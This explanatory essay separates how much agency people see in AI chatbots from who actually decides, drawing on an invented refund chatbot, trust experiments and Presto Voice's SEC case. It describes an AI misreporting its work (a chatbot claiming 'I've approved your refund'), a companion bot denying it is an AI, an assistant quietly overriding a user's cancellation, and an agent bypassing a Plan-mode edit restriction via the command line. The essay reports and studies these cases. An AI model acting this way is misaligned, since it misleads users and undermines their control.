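# Who seems to decide and who does: perceived agency and decision authority in AI products

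## Who decides what a conversational product does

Conversational AI products are programs that people operate by writing or speaking in ordinary language, such as customer-service chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and general assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Most now run on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Because the replies are in the first person and follow on from the last message, people easily assume that the product makes decisions. Often the authority to decide lies elsewhere, in a company's rules or a few lines of code, or with an unseen employee or the user.

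Perceived agency is the degree to which people take a system to have aims and make choices of its own. Decision authority is the power to settle whether an action happens, by starting, choosing, approving, stopping or reversing it. A researcher has to study a product's users to learn about perceived agency, and its software, access rights and staff to learn about decision authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a method for measuring who can do what in systems built on language models, defines authority in much the same way, as a granted power "to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources".

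Decision authority differs from capability, which is what a system could do well if allowed. A model may correctly work out how much a customer should be paid but have no means of paying it. A line of code that compares a claim with a fixed sum has almost no capability, yet it can release payments. Decision authority also differs from legal responsibility. Courts and legislatures decide by their own rules who must answer for an outcome, and a company may owe compensation for a message that nobody there approved.

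Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot for a refund, and the chatbot replies, "I've approved your refund." The language model wrote that sentence, but it doesn't approve any refunds. The shop has written a rule into its payment code that lets claims of up to $50 go through automatically. Larger claims go to staff, who grant 60% of them.

### How many components come to share one voice

A language model carries nothing over from one message to the next. It computes each reply from a text that the product assembles, which includes the transcript so far, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see), and often notes saved from earlier conversations. Two companies may be involved, a developer that builds the model or system and a deployer that offers it to users. The invented shop is a deployer and probably rents its model from a developer.

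Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, says that the interface through which other companies' software calls the Claude models keeps no record of a conversation by default, so the software sends the whole history with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation for a short time.) The earlier replies in that history need not come from Claude; the guide tells programmers, "You can write them yourself". A deployer can also add a new system instruction partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the original one. So when the tenth reply refers to what "I" said in the ninth, a programmer may have written the ninth.

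A stable persona, a running transcript and saved memory together create the appearance of one lasting speaker, which is called conversational continuity. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one character, traces the persona to the choice of training data, later fine-tuning, the system prompt, the published documents in which developers set out a model's intended values, and decisions about what to display. Most products end up with the same friendly, helpful assistant, although a much wider range of characters is possible.

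A conversation continues even when the model changes. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that deployed systems routinely switch models mid-conversation because of upgrades, fallbacks and routing between providers. The new model then continues a dialogue that another model wrote. To measure the effects, they ran one model for the early turns and a second for the last turn, then compared the result with an unswitched conversation. They found that even a single handoff had effects.

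A router is software that chooses which model answers each message. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing one for safety in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that chats on sensitive and emotional topics might switch to another model, message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that many users had found OpenAI's routing opaque. By then, the automatic switch to a slower reasoning model had become an optional setting. The user's employer may also make the choice. On business accounts, one workspace setting sends the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, according to an OpenAI help page.

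At Anthropic, a safety filter can trigger a switch between models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that decline certain requests, after which another Claude model can usually answer. With some models, the company's own apps switch by default. If a user turns this setting off, the conversation pauses instead, according to an Anthropic support page. The user may therefore see a single speaker when the response depends on a filter, two models and a setting the user has never opened.

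The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He describes them as virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to a model or a piece of hardware. If Chalmers is right, the single speaker that users perceive is more than an appearance. That would not change who decides on the refund, because the entity has only the powers that the shop's software gives it.

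### Where a decision can sit

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a refund to separate three events that look like one in a chat window. First, the model produces the text "process the refund", which is only information. A planning component then adopts that text as its next step, which is the decision. Finally, the money moves, which is the action. According to the paper, each event needs its own control, and a system that passes the model's text straight to a payment tool as a command has no governance.

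Such shortcuts are common. In many current systems, according to *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), a single call to the model interprets the situation, estimates what matters, selects the action and writes the reply. The paper proposes moving the selection into an explicit function, which receives a stated context and picks one action from a fixed list, always the same one for the same input. When something goes wrong, an engineer can then tell whether the context, the rule or the execution was at fault. The paper acknowledges that the context may still be noisy, so a model with no power to approve payments can still influence them. In the shop's case, if the model records a claim as $45 when the customer wrote $450, the $50 rule will be applied correctly but the shop will pay the wrong sum.

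In the shop, the decision about a refund could be made in any of several places. The model determines the wording of the reply and whether a complaint counts as a refund claim. The system prompt may instruct it to offer an exchange first. A router may send angry messages to a different model or to a person. Tool permissions determine which other programs the model can call. For example, they might let it look up an order and submit a claim but not issue a payment. The payment code applies the $50 rule, and staff handle larger claims. Company policy underlies all of these. A manager chose the $50 figure and could change it to $20 tomorrow without changing the reply customers see.

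### Instructed and enforced limits

Restrictions on what a product may do are either instructed or enforced. An instructed limit is written in a prompt and holds only if the model follows it, while an enforced limit is built into code or access rights and holds whatever the model outputs. A promise of restraint is therefore more reliable when the limit behind it is enforced.

An example in Anthropic's documentation includes both an instructed limit and an enforced one. The instructed limit is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. According to the page, such an instruction does not guarantee how the response starts, so the sample program enforces a limit by checking that the answer is A, B or C and raising an error if it is anything else.

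Some rules are easier to enforce in code than others. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the conduct of other AI systems, lists eight rules for an agent that handles an online retailer's refunds. Among them, the agent must refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, escalate the case if the customer is not eligible, and finish with a reply "asserting only what the observations support". A programmer could enforce the rule about the amount by making the payment tool reject any other amount. The rule about the reply is much harder to enforce, because a program would have to judge what a sentence implies. The invented chatbot would break that rule whenever it told a customer with a large claim that it had approved the refund.

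Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, looked for both kinds of limit in the code of twelve open-source projects, mostly AI companions and personal assistants. They asked, among other things, who has the final say over a message the user did not request. The assistant Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours, and the companion N.E.K.O has code that pauses contact after the user says goodbye. The assistant GAIA relies on its prompt, which tells the model to stop quietly if a background run has started by mistake, but no code enforces this. The add-on dylan-heartbeat runs the model on a timer when no user has written, and sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the output is an explicit marker for no action.

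An unwanted message therefore has a different cause in each product. In Sentient the developer's checks missed a case, in GAIA the model did not follow its instructions, and in dylan-heartbeat the software may have worked exactly as its author intended. The user cannot tell which of these happened. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so their comparison shows what makes the final decision in each product, but not how often a model breaks the limits in its instructions.

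Enforced limits can also fail if they block one route to a result and leave another open. Chen and colleagues listed 599 consequential outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and determined which ones three AI coding tools could bring about under different settings. One of the tools, OpenCode, has a Plan setting that stops its main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent can still change them through the command line. Plan and the unrestricted Build setting allowed the same 537 outcomes, none of which required the user's participation. The Plan mode of a rival tool, Gemini CLI, removes the command line altogether and allows only 76. The shop would repeat OpenCode's mistake if it barred its chatbot from issuing payments but let it hand out gift vouchers of any value.

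### The steps of an action

Often no single party decides on an action, because the action has several steps and different parties may control them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for companies that automate their supply chains, concludes that because authority can be spread over several stages, a company has to work out at which stages people should keep oversight, not just whether the system is autonomous. The table traces two claims through the invented shop.

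| Step | A $30 claim | A $400 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Customer | Customer |
| Propose | Model, by submitting the claim | Model, by submitting the claim |
| Choose | Payment code, by the $50 rule | Staff member |
| Approve | Management, in advance, by setting the rule | Staff member |
| Carry out | Payment code | Payment code, on the staff member's instruction |
| Stop | Nobody in practice, as the money leaves at once | Staff member, until the money leaves |
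| Reverse | Accounts staff | Accounts staff |

The model appears in only one row, but its sentence implies that the model also handled another. This does no harm for the $30 claim, since the money arrives, but for the $400 claim the sentence describes a step as finished before a person has begun it.

Chen and colleagues offer a more formal way to read such a table. For each outcome, they identify the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of participants, human or software, that can bring about the outcome only if every member takes part. In their banking illustration, a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone, but one without access cannot. If the bank requires a separate payment reviewer, the case handler and reviewer must act together. The shop's $400 refund is like this last case because no group can issue it without a staff member.

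An older scheme comes from research on aircraft, power plants and other automated machinery. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function to a different level on a ten-step scale. At the bottom, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves, as today's AI agents do when they show approval prompts. Further up, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the top it acts and ignores the person.

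On this scheme, the shop has heavily automated the first two functions for every claim, since software fetches the order and reads the complaint. Software also makes every payment. The two claims differ only in the third function, selecting the decision, which is near the top of the scale for the $30 claim and near the bottom for the $400 claim. A customer sees the first two functions result in a quick, well-informed reply in the chat, and can easily infer that the third is just as automated.

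In a reply to their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real plants. The four functions and ten levels are still a useful vocabulary for who is supposed to do what, but they are a poor basis for predicting how a person at level five will respond to an approval prompt after seeing dozens that day.

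### Trust calibration and the price of a wrong guess

Suppose the customer with the $400 claim reads "I've approved your refund" and is 95% sure she will get the money. Her expected refund is 0.95 × $400 = $380. But staff grant only 60% of such claims, so the expected value is actually 0.60 × $400 = $240, which is $140 less than she thinks. She may cancel a dispute with her bank or spend the money before she has it.

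The $140 comes from her belief that the chatbot may have the authority to grant her claim. Suppose that the chatbot's message has no influence on the staff, that she knows how often staff grant claims, and that a chatbot with real authority would always pay after such a message. Let *q* be her confidence that the chatbot has that authority. Her overall confidence is then *q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which equals 0.95 when *q* is 0.875. If *q* were zero, her estimate would fall to $240. She may be right about everything else, including that the chatbot understood her complaint, found the right order and read the policy properly. Because her mistake is about the chatbot's authority rather than its competence, a more capable model would not improve her odds. It would help her only if its replies were more accurate about who decides.

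The standard account of such mismatches is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it when they should not, while people who distrust it reject help they could use. This idea needs a slight extension for conversational products. Trust calibration here is the match between how far people rely on a system and how far it deserves reliance, and a system may not deserve it because it lacks the power to do what its replies promise.

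Lee and See add a second measure, functional specificity, which is the extent to which a person trusts particular functions of a system instead of the whole. A customer who is 95% sure of a $30 refund expects $28.50 and will receive $30, so she trusts the chatbot slightly too little. If the chatbot says the same thing about a $400 refund and she is just as sure, she trusts it far too much. A customer with high functional specificity would relax about the small claim and wait for an email about the large one, but the chatbot sounds the same in both cases, so she has no cue to treat them differently.

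Experience can even make things worse. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can be based on: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A regular customer who has received five small refunds has excellent evidence about performance, but it misleads her about her sixth claim, for $400, because a different process handles it. She lacks information about process, which the shop could supply in one line: "I've sent your claim to our staff, who will decide."

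### The two directions of error

The customer thought the system made a decision that it did not make. It is just as possible to make the opposite mistake and think a person decides when the software has in effect settled the matter before that person acts. The shop might, for example, give its staff a screen on which a model has already ticked "grant" or "refuse", and a target of 300 claims a day. Staff who confirm nearly every tick still hold the approval step in the table, but in practice the model decides the $400 claims. The customer's belief that the software had ruled on her refund would then be closer to the truth than the shop's description of its procedure.

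Accidents of this second kind are much older than chatbots. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew had the authority to correct the course but did not intervene, and the ship drifted for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reproduces the pattern with a writing assistant that gives a user's past more weight than the user's current instruction. In a test with 360 participants, one version of the assistant openly resisted an instruction to cancel. Fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent were faithful to the instruction. Another version, without protest, wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead of a cancellation. People sent letters about as often as usual, and 75.0% sent the suspension letter. Some of them may have come to prefer a suspension, so the figure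 may overstate the loss of control. However, eleven of the senders reported afterwards that they had still wanted to cancel, so although they made the final click, they had carried out the assistant's version of the request instead of their own.

The two errors need different fixes. A customer who overrates a chatbot's authority needs to learn who decides, and a truthful message can explain this. The shop's staff already know they are in charge, so telling them would change very little. They would need time to read each claim, a screen that does not fill in the decision for them, and the freedom to disagree with the model without missing their target.

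## Experiments on human-like chatbots, perceived agency and trust

There is fairly good experimental evidence that giving a chatbot a name, a warm tone and the word "I" leads people to see it as an agent. People who see it as an agent trust it too much in some settings but not in others. These two effects are a common explanation for why people overrate a chatbot's authority, but researchers have hardly begun to measure what users believe about who decides.

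### Human-likeness, trust and belief about who decides

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from anthropomorphic design, the names, voices and emotional language that designers add to a product. These features do not guarantee that users will see the product as human-like, so experimenters have to check whether users do. The review also divides perceiving a mind into perceiving agency, such as planning and self-control, and perceiving experience, such as pain and pleasure. A person can believe that a chatbot makes plans without believing that it has feelings.

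Studies in this field use three measures that readers easily confuse. Human-likeness is how human a product seems, usually on a scale from machine-like to human-like. Trust is an attitude, which researchers ask about directly or infer from behaviour, such as how much money a person hands over. Belief about who decides is the user's view of whether decision authority lies with the model, a fixed rule, an employee or the user. Perceived agency is related to this belief but separate from it. People may think that a chatbot has aims of its own and still know that it cannot issue a refund. They don't think a ticket barrier has aims, even though its software decides who gets onto the platform.

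Researchers cannot infer from a trust score who a customer thinks makes the decision. The invented shop's customer with the $400 claim was overconfident because she thought the chatbot had probably approved it. Another customer might know that staff will decide but be just as confident because he overestimates how many claims they grant. Both could get the same score on a trust questionnaire. A message saying that staff decide would correct the first customer's mistake but wouldn't reduce the second's overconfidence.

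### A car named Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports an experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded voice. The voice followed the same script that an experimenter spoke to the second group. Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that the work came through a grant with General Motors, when carmakers wanted to know whether people would trust such vehicles.

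Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. The researchers counted these ratings as anthropomorphism, although a good self-driving car does sense, anticipate and plan. To measure trust, they combined eight questions with two reactions to a staged crash that almost nobody could avoid: the change in the driver's heart rate and how startled the driver looked on video.

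Iris's drivers scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on overall trust than drivers of the nameless self-driving car, a medium-sized difference. They were also 0.68 standard deviations calmer in the crash, but their answers to the trust questions did not differ significantly from the other group's (p = 0.14, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Calmness is a debatable sign of trust, since a voice in the cabin may soothe people without changing what they would let the car do. Iris's drivers also blamed their car less for the crash, which another driver had clearly caused.

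The nameless self-driving car differed from the ordinary car in who did the driving, while Iris added only a name, gender and voice to the nameless car. Handing over the driving had a larger effect than adding these features, both on ratings of the car's mind (1.44 against 0.65 standard deviations) and on overall trust (0.93 against 0.48). The researchers' analysis suggested that the mind ratings accounted for the differences in trust, but it placed all three cars on one scale, so it cannot isolate what the name and voice contributed. They asked participants how willing they were to give up control to the car, but not who was in control.

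Later research has made the finding look less general, but *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, still cites it as evidence of a link between human-likeness and trust.

*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* also cites a robot experiment in which human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust. *Talking body* summarises two meta-analyses that found human-like features increased trust on average. One covered 78 studies of robots, and the other covered 108 samples of people dealing with robots, chatbots and other service agents. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes an experiment in which young adults found a customer-service agent more human-like, and trusted it more, when it used "I" and paused before replying.

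Other experiments found no effect, or found one only under certain conditions. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, report that simple cues neither made an automated agent seem more human nor improved trust in it. A later study, *Driving With Agents*, found that the human-likeness of an in-car agent had no overall effect on trust or on drivers' sense of control, although its effect depended on whether the agent had a physical body. Wording alone seems to have little effect. When *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared human-like and plain descriptions of products, women preferred to trust the human-like version 49% of the time and men 53%. The pooled averages may well be right for robots and voices, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a particular cue in a text chatbot.

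### Six countries and a game with money

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the claim with OpenAI's GPT-4o in participants' own languages. In a preliminary study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects and then rated it. Almost 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious. But when the researchers asked open questions about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and the speed of its replies (22.5%). Answering a rating scale may therefore lead people to consider an idea that hardly any of them would raise themselves.

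The main experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, all of whom knew they were talking to a language model. The researchers created four versions of the chatbot by setting each of two factors high or low. The first factor, design characteristics, covered presentation. At the high setting, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. At the low setting, it had a robot emoji and a quick, neutral delivery. The second factor, conversational sociability, covered warmth, empathy, social follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style. At the low setting, the chatbot kept mainly to facts and the task.

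On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot 0.386 points more human-like when its design characteristics and sociability were both high than when both were low (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Design characteristics alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone 0.181, so the combined effect is almost exactly their sum. This effect is modest, just under a tenth of the scale's range. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

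Ratings varied more between countries than between designs. In the preliminary study, the average rating was 3.98 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, but 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. That gap is nearly twice the effect of the redesign, though part of it may arise because people in different countries use rating scales differently. In the main experiment, the most human-like version scored significantly higher than the least human-like one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Only about 100 people per country used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in the other three countries.

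The researchers measured trust with questions and with a game. Each participant received 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and could send any number *x* of them to the chatbot. The chatbot received 3*x* and chose an amount *y* to send back, which left the participant with 100 − *x* + *y*. For example, a participant who sent 40 points and got back 60, half of the 120 the chatbot received, would finish with 120. Participants gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received.

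Participants sent practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, p = 0.969). Further tests gave good evidence against a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either. Engagement did rise significantly, with people sending 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most human-like version. The chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged them.

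Results again differed by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, were more eager to use it again and were more inclined to see it as a friend. Japanese participants whose chatbot was human-like but lacked the added warmth scored lower on all three measures. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. An upload error kept them from formally registering their analysis plan before they collected the data. Three of the four work for Google, which sells conversational AI, and the fourth did the research while affiliated with it.

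The game cannot show whether a friendlier chatbot makes people think it is in charge when it is not. The researchers told everyone that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points, and the chatbot really did choose how much to return, so every version had the same stated aim and the same power. The game therefore measures how much money people will give to a chatbot that they know controls the outcome.

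### A month with Day

Four minutes of small talk may also be too short for people to form a view of a chatbot's intentions. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it over about a month, in roughly 192 sessions totalling about 75 hours. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a selection of memories and a set of goals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages using these notes.

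The researchers also had Day use one of two strategies, depending on the date. With the "vertical" strategy, it kept asking about a subject even when the person tried to deflect. With the "horizontal" strategy, it said it was bored and changed the subject.

Both strategies led participants to see intention in Day. Half said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because of its persistent questions, and some felt pushed. They took abrupt changes of topic as Day deliberately taking over the conversation. The researchers judged memory of earlier chats to be the strongest cue of agency. Resistance also suggested agency. When one man tried to drop a subject, Day protested that it was "invested now", and he recalled this as one of the first moments that felt different from using a tool. Participants also read refusals as Day setting its own boundaries, although the researchers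 could not tell whether the refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards.

More human-like behaviour did not always help. Five participants objected when Day described physical acts such as making coffee, and some said this damaged their trust. Eight found Day scripted because it repeated itself.

In a final interview, the researchers took each person through their own chat history, showed them excerpts from other people's chats, and then revealed the profile, memories, goals and strategy behind Day's messages. The disclosure changed how all 22 understood their conversations. One had thought Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but realised that the horizontal strategy never went deeper with anyone. Eleven became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to adapt to them. One woman concluded that Day had been the mastermind of the conversation. Another thought the disclosure made no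 difference, comparing Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without understanding how it works.

Even so, participants kept saying that Day "wanted" or "decided" things, and 16 still credited it with adapting to them. The wording is weak evidence of what they believed, because people also say that a car wants to pull to the left. Crediting Day with adapting was reasonable, since a model that receives the transcript can adjust its replies to it. But participants could not tell from the chat who had chosen the strategy. When Day changed the subject out of "boredom", Claude wrote the sentence, but the researchers had written the instruction and picked the date it took effect. The participant could still refuse the new subject or leave.

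The study has no comparison group, and the researchers prompted Day to present itself as human, although the consent form had said it was an AI. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. A companion that admitted being an AI might have left a different impression. Yun and colleagues come closer than the other experimenters to asking who decides, but their interviews concern control of a conversation, where a wrong belief about who is in control does little harm.

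### Approving a business trip

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, varied the user's power over a chatbot's actions, whereas Yun and colleagues had varied only what users knew about the chatbot. Employed adults in Germany asked a chatbot to file a travel request for a fictional employee going from Hamburg to Munich. In one version, the software filed the request as soon as the model had enough details. In the other, code intercepted the model's attempt to file and made it ask the user first. The request went through only after the model called a second function to confirm the user's approval. The user could therefore stop the filing, but the model still had to interpret the user's answer.

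The abstract reports 451 participants, while the analysis covers 462. Each person used one version and then rated trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. "Perceived autonomy" here means the user's own sense of control, not how autonomous the chatbot seemed. Participants rated it through statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done".

Confirmation had no significant effect on any of the five ratings individually, including trust and perceived autonomy. A test of all five together found a barely significant difference between the versions (p = 0.047), which accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in the combined scores. Age and gender had clearer effects on some ratings, particularly usefulness.

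Users therefore had a real share of decision authority but, judging by these ratings, barely noticed it. This may be because the details came from a script, the trip was imaginary, and everyone wanted the request filed, so the power to refuse was worth very little. People who saw only one version also had nothing to compare it with. The result might be different for a payment from the user's own account. Unlike Schimmelpfennig and colleagues with their trust game, Hennekeuser and colleagues did not test whether the two versions were equivalent, so a small effect on trust or autonomy remains possible.

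People can also see a chatbot as more human-like when they have more control over it. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders for adjusting a chatbot's personality during a conversation. Participants valued the autonomy and reported seeing the chatbot as more human-like and trusting it more. Because they had set its personality themselves, a high human-likeness score does not prove that people think the system is in charge.

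### The missing measurement

The table shows what the four main studies measured.

| Study | What changed | Human-likeness | Trust | Belief about who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Self-driving; name, gender and voice | Ratings of the car's mental abilities | Questions, heart rate and startle | Not measured |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Presentation and sociability | Ten ratings, including "humanlike" | Questions and a money game | Not measured |
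| Yun and colleagues | Conversational strategy; disclosure | Interview remarks | Interview remarks | Interview remarks on control of the conversation |
| Hennekeuser and colleagues | Whether the user confirms an action | Not measured | Four questions | Only the user's sense of their own control |

None of these experiments compared people's beliefs about who would make the final decision on a consequential action with the system's actual permissions. They can therefore show that trust rose or fell, but not that people were wrong about the chatbot's authority, so they only partly test trust calibration.

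An experiment at the invented shop could fill the gap by varying presentation and authority separately. Half the customers would talk to a warm chatbot with a name and half to a plain one. In each group, the payment code would settle some claims and staff would settle the others. Before learning the outcome, customers would show who they thought would decide by dividing 100 points among the chatbot, a fixed rule, an employee and themselves. They would separately estimate their chance of being paid.

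If customers gave the warm chatbot more points on claims that staff decide, the human-like design would be misleading them about who decides. If the design raised only their estimates of their chances of being paid, it would be making them more optimistic about a decision they correctly attributed to staff. The shop could also record which customers dropped a dispute with their bank before the money arrived, to see whether either belief changed what they did.

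## Presto Voice: an ordering system sold as automatic and run by people

In the invented shop, a customer credits a chatbot with a decision that staff will make. Presto Voice, a real product for taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs, had a similar division of labour. Presto Automation, the California restaurant-technology company that sold it, told investors that the product eliminated human order taking, while workers in the Philippines and India were typing in most of the orders.

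The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, investigated those statements. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), describes in detail how the product worked. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### Who took the order

Presto earned most of its revenue from tablets that diners used to pay at the table. When it moved into AI in 2021, it had no voice system ready to sell, so it licensed one from another company, Hi Auto. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology. Presto's public filings called that technology "our technology", which the SEC found misleading.

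In September 2022 Presto went public by merging with a listed shell company, and it began installing units that ran on its own software. A diner using one of these units ordered aloud in ordinary language. Speech-recognition software turned the words into text on the screen of a worker abroad, who entered the order into the ordering system. Software then converted the confirmation into audio and played it to the diner. Presto also promoted celebrity voices for the system, citing its own survey, in which 68% of people aged 18 to 44 said they would be significantly more likely to visit a drive-through that had one.

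In this first version of Presto's own software, workers entered every order. The SEC found that the software could not process an order without them, so they were doing a necessary step rather than supervising. The software could still cause a wrong order, for example by transcribing "no onions" as "more onions", much as a wrongly recorded claim could affect the result in the invented shop.

In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders by itself. Workers still entered about 70% of the orders it handled until at least December. Most restaurants using Presto's own technology kept the original version throughout that period.

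A diner who thought a machine was taking the order was therefore mostly wrong, but the mistake did little harm, since the diner had chosen the meal and would probably get it. The workers' role mattered more to investors, because if every order needs a worker, the wage bill grows with sales. Presto acknowledged this in late 2023, when it told investors that it expected to need less human input over time and that this would improve its economics. The SEC brought its case under securities law, which protects investors, and made no finding about whether diners were deceived.

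### A 95% rate that left out the people doing the work

In presentations to investors in 2022 and January 2023, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, which used Hi Auto's system. Hi Auto had supplied the earlier figures, and Presto had not verified them. The January 2023 presentation also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to the SEC, Presto used the two terms interchangeably for orders completed without help from restaurant staff, so an order counted even if a worker in Manila had typed in all of it.

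The table shows how either version of Presto's software could have a 95% rate. It assumes restaurant staff step in on five orders out of 100.

| Out of 100 orders | Original version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Remote workers enter the order | 100 | 70 |
| Restaurant staff step in | 5 | 5 |
| "Non-intervention" rate | 95% | 95% |
| No person takes part | 0 | 25 to 30 |

The last figure for the later version is a range because remote workers and restaurant staff can step in on the same order. If the staff step in only on orders that remote workers have entered, the software completes 30 orders without human help. If the five orders the staff step in on are all ones the software was handling by itself, it completes 25.

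The table combines figures from different dates. Presto claimed the rate of more than 95% in January 2023, before the later version existed, and the 70% comes from the tests between June and December. By December 2023, when Presto published a fuller account, the average non-intervention rate across restaurants using its own technology was 85%, and only certain locations reached 95%. With the original version, a fall from 95% to 85% would mean restaurant staff stepped in on 15 of every 100 orders instead of five, but a person would still have handled every order.

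The measure is useful to a restaurant owner, who wants to know how much of her own employees' time the system saves and doesn't have the remote workers on her payroll, since Presto employs them. An investor in Presto needs to know about both groups. The experience of a stock analyst who followed the company supports the SEC's position. The analyst had understood the rates to cover any human intervention and learned otherwise only from a filing in November 2023.

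Presto's executives had seen the problem much earlier. In October 2022, one of them warned colleagues not to use the phrase "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later, another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto could have prevented the misunderstanding by also publishing the share of orders that no person had entered.

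### Using human help and concealing it

In remarks to investors in late 2023, Presto defended its use of "humans in the loop", meaning people who take part in an automated process, as common in the AI industry. It said its workers were a competitive advantage because they made sure diners got the right food, and predicted that their share of the work would shrink.

This is a reasonable defence of using workers. A restaurant can't serve wrong orders for a year while the software improves, and people can keep the service reliable in the meantime. Presto also planned to reduce their role. In a December 2023 filing, it set a target of bringing the more advanced version to over 80% of the restaurants that used its own technology by the end of March 2024.

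The SEC objected to Presto's statements about the workers, not to its use of them. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. In October 2023, after learning of the investigation, it disclosed that off-site workers would "enter, review, validate and correct orders". Most restaurants had the same version of the software when Presto made the earlier claims and the later disclosure. A company can therefore rely on people as heavily as Presto did and still describe its product accurately. The defence would have been stronger if Presto had described human order taking as a stage it was still in, rather than claiming to have eliminated it.

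The SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist from violating the securities laws. One of the provisions involved, Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, covers untrue or misleading statements made through negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive. The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for checking the accuracy of its filings. It imposed no civil penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and remedial steps in its summary of the case (SEC, 2025). According to the order, the commission also considered the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months before the order, so the outcome is a poor guide to what a financially healthy company would pay for similar statements.

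In May 2024 Presto (2024) launched "Presto Voice with Pure AI", a version meant to work without the remote staff, which it described as autonomous and "without humans-in-the-loop". Restaurant Dive, a trade publication, reported that the system would still hand over to restaurant employees when it detected that it could not complete an order. Three months before the launch, Presto had reported that its most advanced version needed human intervention at least 70% of the time. The company did not respond when Restaurant Dive asked how it had improved the technology so much.

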